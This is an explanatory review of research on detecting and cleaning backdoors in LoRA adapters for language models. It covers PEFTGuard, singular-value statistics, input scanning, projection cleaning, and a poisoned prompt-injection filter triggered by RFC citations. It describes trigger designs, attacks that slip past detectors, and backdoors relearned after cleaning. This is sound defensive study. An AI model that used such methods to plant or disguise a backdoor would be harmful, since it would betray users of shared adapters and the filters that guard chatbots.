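In the poisoned AG News adapters, the trigger makes the model classify any news item as "World". Two other datasets, `toxic-backdoors-alpaca` and `toxic-backdoors-hard`, train a model to follow general instructions but give toxic answers when the trigger appears.

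The backdoors vary in strength, and in one group the trigger worked only 11.2% of the time. Sun and colleagues kept the weak ones because even an unreliable backdoor can do harm.

### From weights to a verdict

PEFTGuard turns an adapter into a verdict in four steps:

1. It takes the adapter's changes to the attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate the words of a text to each other. Each attention layer has four main matrices, and PEFTGuard normally reads the changes to two of them, called query and value.
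2. It multiplies B by A for each matrix to get the full-size change. Adapters of different ranks store A and B in different shapes, but the product always has the shape of the original matrix.
3. It stacks these grids into one block. For Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 32 attention layers, the block has 64 grids of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion numbers in total.
4. It passes the block to a neural network, which outputs "harmless" or "backdoored".

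The network begins with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the grids and produces a much smaller set of numbers. Fully connected layers, in which every input connects to every unit, then use those numbers to classify the adapter. Without the convolutional layer, connecting 1.07 billion inputs to 100 units would require 107 billion weights, far more than Llama-2-7B has.

Sun and colleagues also tried simpler ways of shrinking the block. Averaging neighbouring numbers cut accuracy from 98.33% to 50%, no better than guessing, while keeping only the largest number in each area gave 89.33%. Averaging therefore seems to remove the local patterns that reveal a backdoor. Two deeper networks did about as well as the original, at 96.33% and 98.00%.

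A typical classifier was trained on 360 adapters, with 40 more used to check progress during training and 100 for the final test. In one experiment with less data, accuracy was 97% with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

A classifier works only on inputs of the size it was trained on, so a base model with more layers or larger matrices needs a new classifier. Sun and colleagues shrank the inputs from different base models to a common size and report that detection stayed strong. They leave open whether such a classifier would work on a base model absent from its training data.

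### Accuracy on familiar attacks

On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard classified every test adapter correctly for SQuAD and for both instruction-following datasets. The results for the other two tasks were nearly as good:

| Task | InsertSent | RIPPLES | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 98.33% | 100% | 99.33% | 100% |
| IMDB | 99.33% | 100% | 99.00% | 99.67% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs of the classifier. With 100 adapters per test, the lowest figure, 98.33%, means five errors in 300 classifications.

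Sun and colleagues got similar results when they trained new classifiers for other kinds of adapters (98% to 100%) and for the six other language models (98.33% to 100%). PEFTGuard also reached more than 99% on an image classifier and on a model that answers questions about pictures.

Four older detectors did much worse than PEFTGuard. On adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, PEFTGuard scored 98.33%, the best of the four scored 88%, and two scored 50%. Only one of the four could handle the instruction-following task, and it scored 51%, close to guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older tools were built for models that choose between fixed labels.

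These results are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Each classifier was tested on the same attack, task and base model it was trained on. The harmless adapters in each test came from the same task as the poisoned ones, so the two groups differed mainly in whether their training data was poisoned. Real hubs host many harmless adapters with unusual behavior, such as answering everything in Shakespearean English, and PADBench doesn't show how PEFTGuard would classify them.

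PEFTGuard caught every adapter in the group with weak backdoors, where the trigger worked only 11.2% of the time, so it may be detecting traces of the poisoned training data more than a working backdoor. That would help a hub, which would want to remove such an adapter anyway, but it might also cause false alarms on adapters whose harmless training data was odd in a similar way.

### Adapters unlike the training set

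Sun and colleagues tested classifiers on adapters that differed from the training data in one respect at a time. Changing the rank made little difference to accuracy. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was between 96% and 100% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048.

Three LoRA variants also caused few problems, with accuracy of at least 99%. The exception was AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Accuracy there fell to 50%, and the AUC was 0.000. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored adapter a more suspicious score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On AdaLoRA, practically every backdoored adapter received a less suspicious score than every harmless one. Reversing the scores would have corrected the ranking, but a defender can't know when to reverse them.

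Unfamiliar attacks were a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the four AG News attacks and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 pairs, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. The AUC was usually much better, between 0.66 and 0.99, so the classifiers often ranked the adapters fairly well but used the wrong threshold to separate harmless from backdoored ones. Correcting the threshold would require labelled examples of the new attack, which a defender wouldn't have.

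Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on an unfamiliar attack to at least 90% by training on the other three attacks together. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to place items of the same class close together and items of different classes far apart, and then averaged the weights of three classifiers trained this way. With Syntactic as the unfamiliar attack, accuracy was 91% with both steps, 74% without contrastive learning and 68% without averaging.

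In *Z-PEFT*, another group (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) also trained PEFTGuard on three of the AG News attacks and tested it on the fourth, but got less favourable results.

| Attack left out of training | Original accuracy | Original AUC | AUC in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 93% | 0.922 | 0.802 |
| RIPPLES | 90% | 0.946 | 0.822 |
| Syntactic | 91% | 0.993 | 0.850 |
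| StyleBkd | 95% | 0.989 | 0.884 |

Pitzalis and colleagues limited training to 24 hours, enough for PEFTGuard to make almost three passes through the training data. Longer training, or the averaging step, might have narrowed the gap. The researchers were also promoting a competing detector, which uses a few summary statistics for each part of the adapter and scored an average AUC of 0.94 after about half an hour of training.

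Their time limit does reflect a real memory problem. One Llama-2-7B adapter takes up about 4 GiB once PEFTGuard has multiplied out its matrices, so the 850 training adapters would have needed 3.3 TiB. The team had to load them from disk as needed, which slowed training.

Even the better set of figures comes only from tests in which the unfamiliar attack targeted the same task and base model as the familiar ones. A real attacker could change the attack, the task and the base model.

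### Attackers who adapt

Because PADBench is public, an attacker could train a copy of PEFTGuard and use it to disguise a backdoored adapter. Sun and colleagues tested this, assuming the attacker has the same training data and settings as the defender. They altered backdoored IMDB adapters in several ways, then measured how many got past the real detector and whether the adapters still worked.

Random changes to an adapter's weights never got it past PEFTGuard, even when they were large enough to ruin the adapter. Changes guided by the copy were more successful. Sun and colleagues conclude that PEFTGuard is robust because evading it significantly damages the adapter.

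Their own figures support this only in part. In one test, 92% of the altered adapters escaped detection, but their accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 97.1% to 44.9% and the backdoor almost stopped working. In another, every altered adapter escaped, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 96.9%, so ordinary users would have noticed nothing wrong. The backdoor still worked 45.5% of the time on average, and that rate varied so much between adapters that some probably kept nearly all of the backdoor.

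Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that PEFTGuard detected none of the backdoored adapters made with one published method. A clean result therefore means only that an adapter doesn't resemble the poisoned ones PEFTGuard was trained on, and the adapter may still have a backdoor.

### Cleaning a flagged adapter

Most users can delete a suspicious adapter, but Sun and colleagues also tested ways to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of the adapter. They started from a Llama-2-7B model with a backdoored IMDB adapter and assumed the defender had 5,000 clean reviews.

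| Method | Backdoor still works | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 100% | 96.88% |
| Further training on clean reviews | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. It removed the backdoor but made the model nearly useless for its task. As the paper describes it, the method also requires knowing the trigger, because the preferred examples are texts that contain the trigger and have normal answers.

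Fine-mixing combines the backdoored weights with those of the original clean model, then trains the mixed model on the clean data. It gave the best balance. The model still gave the attacker's chosen answer on 7.2% of the inputs, which is close to normal because a model with no backdoor does so by mistake on 4.6% of the same inputs.

This result covers one adapter, one attack and one task, so it is only weak evidence that Fine-mixing works in general. Fine-mixing's usefulness is also limited, because someone with 5,000 clean labelled reviews could probably train their own adapter instead of using a stranger's.

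Mixing is also a poor fit for adapters because it changes the base model's weights, which an adapter is meant to leave unchanged. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes correcting only the adapter. Its method compares the directions of the adapter's changes with the base model in each layer and corrects them where poisoning seems to have distorted them. In tests on five attacks and three models, it reduced the backdoors' effect, kept performance on ordinary tasks and built each patch in less than 20 seconds.

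### What a hub would need

PEFTGuard is a strong detector for the kinds of attack it was trained on, and the main burden is making the training adapters. Going by the experiment with less data, a hub would need at least 100 to 200 labelled adapters for each base model, and more to cover several attacks and tasks. It would have to repeat this as new base models became popular. All nine base models in PADBench date from 2024 or earlier, so the published set would be of little direct use for most adapters people upload today.

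PEFTGuard's false-positive rate is also unknown, because Sun and colleagues report accuracy and AUC but no separate false-positive rate. A typical test had about 50 harmless adapters, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 6,000 of every 100,000 harmless adapters. A hub would need a much larger test on ordinary uploads before it could label adapters automatically.

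A company that uses one base model for a few known tasks can more easily train a classifier for that model, include harmless adapters like those it expects to download in the training data, and have someone review each alarm. It should also read the list of modified layers in `adapter_config.json`. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers trained on other attention matrices also worked, but a classifier that reads only the query and value matrices can't detect changes anywhere else. The company should treat any other layers an adapter modifies as unchecked.

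## A detector built on the singular values of an adapter

PEFTGuard reads about a billion numbers for each Llama-2-7B adapter and passes them to a neural network. In February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues proposed a detector that reduces an adapter to a few summary statistics and classifies it with logistic regression. The first version of their paper, titled *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered one base model. They have since added two more and changed how they calculate the statistics. Like PEFTGuard, the detector doesn't run the model and needs no knowledge of the trigger.

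### Singular values

An adapter changes a matrix by adding B × A to it, multiplied by a scaling factor. Singular values describe how that change divides into simple pieces, each a single column multiplied by a single row:

B × A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each piece, u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row, both scaled to length 1. The number σ in front is the singular value, which gives the piece's strength. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and their directions are at right angles to one another, so they don't overlap. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces.

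The rank-1 adapter in the first section, with the column (1, 2, 0, −1) and the row (3, 0, 1, 2), has only one nonzero singular value. It equals the length of the column times the length of the row, √6 × √14, or about 9.17.

Each piece measures how closely a layer's input matches v, multiplies the result by σ, and moves the output that far in the direction u. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the adapter mostly makes a single kind of change, even if the matrix has millions of entries.

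### Five statistics for each matrix

The detector calculates five statistics for each matrix. The table shows them for two invented rank-4 adapters. The spread-out adapter has singular values 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the concentrated adapter has 3.0, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

| Statistic | Calculation | Spread-out adapter | Concentrated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 1.0 | 3.0 |
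| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 1.71 | 3.01 |
| Share of the largest | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Kurtosis | from the entries of the matrix | – | – |

In the entropy formula, each p is one singular value divided by the sum of them all, and p₁ is the share of the largest. The spread-out adapter's values add up to 3.4, so its p₁ is 1.0 / 3.4 = 0.29. The concentrated adapter's values add up to 3.45, so its p₁ is 3.0 / 3.45 = 0.87. Entropy is highest when all the singular values are equal, which for four values gives ln 4, or 1.39. It is zero when only one singular value is nonzero.

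Kurtosis depends on the individual entries of the matrix, so it can't be calculated from the singular values alone. It is high when most entries are close to zero and a few are very large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If the entries of a column and a row both follow bell curves, the entries of their product have a kurtosis of about 9, while the sum of 16 such products of equal strength has a kurtosis of about 3.4. Kurtosis therefore also partly measures how concentrated the singular values are.

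The other four statistics take little compute. A rank-16 adapter's singular values are also those of a 16 × 16 matrix, which a computer can derive from B and A without building the full matrix of millions of numbers.

The February version calculates the statistics from B × A and leaves out the scaling factor α / r. The factor multiplies every entry by the same number, so it changes the largest singular value and the overall size but not the share, entropy or kurtosis. A defender who expects adapters with different values of α should multiply by the factor first.

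### From twenty numbers to a verdict

The detector reads an adapter's changes to the query, key, value and output matrices in one attention layer. In the February version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues added the four changes together and took five statistics from the sum. In the revised version, they take the five statistics from each matrix separately, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Adding the changes first can hide a strong component in one matrix behind ordinary changes in the others.

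The numbers then go through three steps:

1. The detector rescales each number to show how unusual it is, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). Suppose the share of the largest singular value averages 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A share of 0.87 then becomes 5.2.
2. Logistic regression multiplies each rescaled number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It converts the total t into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 3 gives 0.95. The weights come from fitting this formula to adapters already known to be harmless or poisoned.
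3. The detector flags the adapter if its score is above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold with labelled adapters that they kept out of the fitting. If the harmless and poisoned scores don't overlap, the threshold goes a quarter of the way into the gap between them.

In the February version, kurtosis and the share of the largest singular value carried about 80% of the total weight. That version also works through an example of one poisoned adapter, but its numbers are inconsistent. It gives a largest singular value of 8.5, a share of 0.92 and an overall size of 12.3. A share of 0.92 leaves only about 0.74 for all the other singular values combined, so the overall size could not exceed about 8.5. The example may be illustrative, and the test results don't depend on it.

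### Why a backdoor might concentrate the change

A rule such as "if the input contains this odd word, give this fixed answer" needs little more than one input pattern and one shift in the output, and a single piece can supply both. The poisoned training examples also all push the weights in much the same direction, so their effects add up. Learning to summarise reports or solve arithmetic problems requires many different responses to many different inputs, which would probably spread the change in the weights over more pieces.

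Some evidence supports this explanation. *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper, shows that the strongest directions in a fine-tuning change correspond to newly learned behaviours. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also checked which words the strongest direction favoured in one of Llama's matrices. They recorded the rank of the word in the attacker's fixed response, using 21 if it was not in the top 20.

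| Share of training examples poisoned | Average rank of the attacker's word |
|---|---|
| 0% (harmless adapters) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

With 5% poisoning, a defender could often read the attacker's response straight from the weights. With 1%, this would almost never work.

The researchers also cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) for the idea that a simple rule dominates the change. The support is indirect, because Luong and Chen studied a backdoor in the base model and a LoRA adapter trained on clean data. They found that the adapter's largest singular values were far smaller than the base model's, so the adapter was usually too weak to override the backdoor. This doesn't show what a backdoor inside an adapter looks like.

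In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) searched poisoned adapters for the smallest set of channels that carried the backdoor, where a channel is one column of B with its matching row of A. In ordinary LoRA adapters, these sets covered half or more of the adapter. This does not necessarily contradict the explanation. Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so a change with a single dominant singular direction can still involve every channel.

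An experiment by Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, supports this reading. They tried to disable the backdoor in a rank-8 adapter. Removing one channel from each matrix left the attack working on 28.7% or 49.2% of test inputs, depending on how they chose the channel, but removing one well-chosen direction instead stopped it completely.

However, the same adapter was much less lopsided than the invented example. Fu and Gao found that the largest singular value accounted for 44.6% of the squared overall size, averaged across the adapter's matrices. That share is 99% for the concentrated adapter in the table and 34% for the spread-out one. An even spread over eight singular values would give 12.5%, so the change was somewhat concentrated, but a harmless adapter might well look similar.

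### No errors on 300 test adapters

In the February version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on 50 harmless and 50 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's small language model. It missed two poisoned adapters and flagged one harmless one, for an accuracy of 97%. They report a false-positive rate under 2%, but one in 50 is exactly 2%, and with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

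The revised version covers one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, the researchers used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the detector and choose its threshold, then tested it on another 50 of each. The detector made no errors on any of the three.

The harmless adapters were trained on ordinary datasets for instruction following, question answering, arithmetic and coding. The poisoned ones had two types of trigger, rare tokens and particular phrases or contexts, and the researchers poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

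No single statistic worked best on all three models. On the same statistic, poisoned adapters could even score higher than harmless ones for one model and lower for another. Logistic regression can handle this by giving the statistic a positive weight for one model and a negative weight for another. But a defender can't use a general rule such as "distrust any adapter with a dominant singular value". The reversal also weakens the explanation that backdoors concentrate the adapter's change to the weights, since that should apply to every model.

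The researchers saw the same pattern across 2,104 adapters from the three families, where the base model affected an adapter's statistics more than poisoning did. Each new base model therefore needs its own detector and its own labelled adapters. The detector needs 500 adapters per model, slightly more than the 400 a typical PEFTGuard classifier used for training and checking, but it takes far less computing power and memory to fit and run.

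### How far the result carries

The test was easy in several ways. The backdoor apparently produced a fixed response built around the word "HACKED", which is a very simple rule. An attacker who wanted a model to write subtly insecure code, or to favour one company's products, would need responses that vary with the input. That might produce a less concentrated change, and the test included no backdoor of this kind.

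The adapters also seem to have changed only one layer. The researchers report applying LoRA at layer 21 and distinguish "the finetuned layer" from the layers they did not fine-tune. Ordinary adapters usually modify many layers. The poisoned adapter that Fu and Gao studied changed 168 matrices in a small model, and an attacker's rule could be spread across all of them. In the detector's test, the whole backdoor had to fit into one layer, which probably made its traces stronger.

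Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues varied the layer and measured how easily they could separate harmless from poisoned adapters, using a combined score from 0 to 1. Layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 27 scored 0.74, but layer 3 scored 0.27 and layer 9 scored 0.07. These results give little reason to expect the detector to work well on a backdoor in an early layer. Changing the rank at layer 21 mattered less, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. The detector also misses changes outside the attention matrices. When Fu and Gao cleaned only the attention matrices of their adapter, the attack still worked on 46.2% of test inputs. When they cleaned only the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, the attack stopped working, but this also removed a much larger part of the adapter.

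*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a different pattern in another set of poisoned adapters. Measures of how far the largest singular values stood out had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing, while entropy averaged over all the matrices reached 0.81. The best statistic, how much the size of the change varied from matrix to matrix, separated the harmless and poisoned adapters perfectly but did not carry over to a larger model. The adapters in this set changed seven matrices in every layer, so the different pattern may come from how widely the change was spread as well as from the attack.

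The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who did might train an adapter whose change to the weights is less concentrated. They expect this to weaken the backdoor but did not test it, and PEFTGuard's results against informed attackers suggest that the backdoor can lose little of its effectiveness.

Finally, as with PEFTGuard, 50 harmless test adapters per model are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

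### Using a flagged adapter anyway

Someone who has no substitute for a flagged adapter may want to keep using it. Otherwise, as Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRAScan*, every false alarm costs the user a useful adapter. Their system checks the inputs instead of judging the adapter as a whole:

1. Before deployment, it runs a small set of ordinary prompts through the model and measures the numbers that matrix A produces at each place where the adapter is attached.
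2. It keeps the 5% of places where these numbers vary least from prompt to prompt.
3. For each new prompt, it looks for spikes at those places, meaning a large value at one or two tokens and small values elsewhere. If the average spike is far above normal, it rejects the prompt before the model answers.

On 75 poisoned adapters for five model families, the system rejected 98.49% of the malicious inputs and made few errors on clean ones. It needs no labelled adapters, but the user has to keep it running for as long as they use the adapter, and a rejected prompt gets no answer.

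The other option is to remove the backdoor. The *LoRA-Patch* method from the previous section leaves the adapter's weights alone and corrects the model's activations as it runs. According to *LoRA-Patch*, this lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the model, which is still too high to be safe.

### Cleaning by projection

Fu and Gao studied projection, which finds the direction in which a backdoor pushes a layer's output and removes that direction from the adapter's B matrix. For example, if the direction is (1, 0) and a column of B is (3, 4), projection turns the column into (0, 4). The adapter can then no longer push the output along that direction, but its effect in directions at right angles to it stays the same.

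To find the direction, Fu and Gao took 12 harmless instructions and added short endings to each. For every matrix, they calculated how the ending changed the adapter's output. They then used singular values again to find the strongest direction common to these changes. On a model with half a billion weights, the calculation takes about a second and the whole process takes less than five seconds.

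The main test adapter was designed to make a small Qwen model answer with a command that downloads and runs a program when the trigger appeared. On 1,000 test inputs, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time before cleaning by projection and never afterwards. Projection also stopped the attack on four of the five other models tested.

The exception was Spark-X2.6-4B, where the original trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao concluded that the backdoor in this model was spread over all eight channels. They had to shrink B to 30% of its strength before the trigger stopped working. An attack with a sentence-structure trigger also still worked 54.2% of the time after they removed one direction.

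The method didn't need the real trigger. Polite endings such as "thank you" worked just as well on the main adapter. Fu and Gao explain that any change in the input must pass through B, which amplifies whatever lies along its strongest direction. The measured differences therefore point roughly in that direction whichever ending the defender adds.

This makes the method convenient, but it also means projection removes the adapter's strongest direction whether or not that direction is malicious. Fu and Gao tried it on a harmless adapter that had taught a model to give short answers. The answers averaged 56 characters before cleaning and 119 after, most of the way back to the base model's 141. They recommend checking for a backdoor first, so cleaning still requires a reliable detector.

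### How the trigger came back

Fu and Gao then tested whether the backdoor was gone. They merged the cleaned adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one epoch (one pass through the examples), the trigger worked on all 12 test prompts. They repeated the same training from several other starting points.

| Starting point | Before training | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
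|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned adapter, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model with no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on harmless data | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Cleaned adapter, six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with harmless directions added | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

Even the clean base model learned the backdoor after two epochs, so the cleaned adapter relearned it only one epoch sooner. It relearned faster because projection had removed only part of its response to the trigger, leaving about 58% after one round of cleaning. Fu and Gao also tried removing more directions. After one epoch of retraining, the trigger worked on 41.7% of prompts when 23% of the response remained, and on none when 12% remained.

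The further training used poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show that training on ordinary data brings back a removed backdoor. To exploit the weakness, an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the user's later training data, and could then also put a backdoor into a clean model with slightly more training. For someone who uses a cleaned adapter without further training, the more serious risks are a backdoor that projection fails to remove and the loss of useful abilities.

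Fu and Gao report that other cleaning methods did little better, and that in most cases the trigger still worked on at least 91.7% of prompts after one epoch. Their comparison includes *LoRA-Patch*, but the method they tested under that name edits B, while the original changes no weights. Their result is therefore probably weak evidence about the original.

Fu and Gao's own stronger repair removes six of the eight directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. It held up best after two epochs, with a success rate of 25% on the 12 prompts, although a larger test with 50 prompts put the rate at 43.3%. Removing six directions takes away about two-thirds of B, so little of the original adapter is left. The method also works best with a harmless adapter trained for a similar task, and a user who has one may not need the suspicious adapter. Training such an adapter on 1,000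 examples took them about nine minutes for the half-billion-weight model.

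## A poisoned security classifier: testing behaviour against reading weights

PEFTGuard and the singular-value detector both judge an adapter without running it, which suits a hub with thousands of files to screen. Someone who wants to use one particular adapter can also load it and see how it answers. In May 2026, Travis Lelle tried both approaches on the same adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the study whose singular-value results appear in the previous section.

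The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, into a filter that labels each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. An injection is a prompt that tries to make an AI system ignore its instructions. Lelle poisoned some of the adapters so that they label a prompt BENIGN if it begins with a certain citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set out internet standards. If a company put a poisoned filter in front of its chatbot, anyone who knew the citation could get an attack past it.

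### What the user would have seen

Lelle trained the harmless version on 546 labelled prompts and the poisoned versions on the same prompts plus a small number of poisoned ones. The test set has 116 other prompts, 60 of them injections.

| Poisoned examples | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Injections caught without the phrase | Injections let through with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 91.7% | 1.7% |
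| 10 | 96.6% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 90.0% | 100% |

With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, the adapter made five mistakes on the 116 ordinary prompts, the same number as the harmless adapter. A user who measured its accuracy before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

Lelle also trained 30 adapters with between 15 and 24 poisoned examples. Their backdoors worked between 31% and 94% of the time on average, and this rate could differ a lot between two adapters with the same number of poisoned examples. These unreliable backdoors were the hardest to detect by testing.

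### What set off the backdoor

To find out what the adapters had learned, Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the injections and counted how many injections got past the classifier. The table gives the results for an adapter with 25 poisoned examples. ISO is an international standards body, OWASP publishes guidance on web security, CWE is a catalogue of software weaknesses, and NIST is the US standards agency.

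| Phrase in front of the injection | Let through |
|---|---|
| The exact phrase from training | 100% |
| The same phrase with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% |
| Another RFC citation with a section number | 92% |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 81% |
| An ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST citation with a section number | 20% |
| The same kinds of citation without a section number | 16% |
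| A section number alone, a legal citation or a random rare phrase | 3% each |
| A claim to be someone in authority | 1% |

The backdoor responded almost entirely to the letters "RFC", although Lelle had expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. Adapters with weaker backdoors depended more on the exact phrase. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor only about half as often as the original.

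This helps a defender up to a point, because they don't have to guess the exact phrase. But a defender who tests with ISO and OWASP citations, and so has covered technical citations in general, could still miss most of the effect. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a similar spread in adapters for image generators, where fragments of the trigger and words close to it in the model's vocabulary usually set off the backdoor too.

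### Testing with a set of probes

The behavioural detector uses a fixed list of 21 phrases, or probes. It puts each one in front of all 60 injections in the test set and records the share that the filter labels BENIGN, which makes 1,260 short answers per adapter. It then reduces the 21 rates to two statistics:

outlier gap = highest rate − average rate

mean attack rate = average rate

For the adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the best probe got every injection past the classifier and the average probe got 30% past, a gap of 70 percentage points. With 20 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 53% and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 points. The harmless adapter's best probe got one injection in 60 past. The gap identifies a backdoor that responds to very few probes, while the mean attack rate rises when a backdoor responds to many.

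Lelle set a threshold for each statistic at the highest score any harmless adapter reached, using four harmless adapters and the 30 with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle then shortened the list of probes, since a real defender wouldn't know the phrase.

| Probes | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Poisoned adapters caught with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the exact phrase | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
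| 20, without the exact phrase | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 with either |
| 15, with no RFC citations | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 (gap), 26 of 30 (mean) |

Leaving out the exact trigger phrase made no difference, because the five other RFC citations set off the backdoor almost as well. Without any RFC citations, the AUC fell to about 0.92 and the detector caught 83% or 87% of the poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic. All the adapters it missed had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable. It caught the stronger ones mainly because they also responded weakly to other technical citations. With an ISO citation, for example, the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples let through 35% to 38% of injections.

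The lack of false alarms means little here because the thresholds were set at the highest harmless score, so they could not flag any of the four harmless adapters. A fifth harmless adapter from the same process would have about a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. Later in the study, a harmless adapter did exceed the threshold, with a gap of 0.031 against 0.025. With 60 injections, two wrong answers to a single probe are enough to push the gap over the threshold.

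A higher threshold would be safer. Lelle calculates that a gap of 0.10 would still catch about 80% of the poisoned adapters if the list includes RFC citations. More test prompts would also help, because each wrong answer would count for less.

The detector also depends on the task, because it counts how often the filter wrongly outputs BENIGN, the only mistake that helps an attacker when there are just two possible answers. An adapter that writes code or summarises reports could misbehave in many more ways, and a defender would first have to decide which to count.

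### Reading the size of the changes

The weight detector examines the adapter without running it. These adapters change seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, or 196 in all. For each one, the detector calculates the overall size of B × A (the Frobenius norm) and divides it by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable. The rank-1 example in the first section has an overall size of 9.17 and 16 entries, which gives 9.17 / 4 = 2.29. The detector's score is the standard deviation of the 196 results, which measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across the matrices.

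On the same 34 adapters, this score had an AUC of 1.000 and detected all 30 poisoned ones, including the six that one or both behavioural statistics had missed without RFC probes. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and does not require guessing the trigger.

The margin was narrow, however. The harmless adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The gap between the two groups is about a third of the harmless group's range. All 34 adapters also shared the same task, data and training settings. Adapters on a real hub differ in all of these, so ordinary variation between them could easily exceed the 1% gap.

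The study also traces this backdoor mainly to the feed-forward matrices. Poisoning made them 2% to 3% larger on average, and the attention matrices only 0.4% to 1.4% larger. Lelle then replaced the output of one type of matrix in a poisoned adapter, four neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a harmless adapter. Doing this to a feed-forward matrix cut the share of injections that got through from 73% to as little as 3%. With the attention layers' value matrix, the share never fell below 47%. PEFTGuard and the singular-value detector normally read only attention matrices, so they might overlook most of a backdoor like this one. The experiment used one poisoned adapter and 30 prompts, which is too little to show how common such backdoors are.

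### Other models and other ranks

Lelle repeated the attack on a larger Qwen model with 7 billion weights and on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, then applied both detectors.

| Base model | Harmless and poisoned adapters, weight test | AUC of the original weight statistic | AUC of the best weight statistic | Adapters judged correctly with the old behavioural thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 1.000 | thresholds set here |
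| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 7 of 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.000 | 4 of 4 |

On the 7B model, the weight detector was not much better than guessing. Even the best of 19 statistics caught only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters when set to avoid false alarms, probably because chance differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison. Poisoning shifted the original statistic by about four times its usual variation among harmless adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only about a quarter of that variation on the 7B model.

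Lelle attributes these chance differences to the random numbers that an adapter starts from. The same random seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned, so the study can't separate the three effects. A defender couldn't subtract the seed's effect from a stranger's adapter anyway. Comparing against more harmless adapters wouldn't make this statistic useful, because the two groups overlap almost completely.

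The behavioural thresholds held on both models. The harmless 7B adapter had a gap of 0.016, and the poisoned ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85, far above the threshold of 0.025. This test was smaller and easier than the one the weight detector failed, because it covered only one harmless adapter on each model and the probes for the 7B model included RFC citations. It shows that the thresholds carry over when the probes are close to the trigger.

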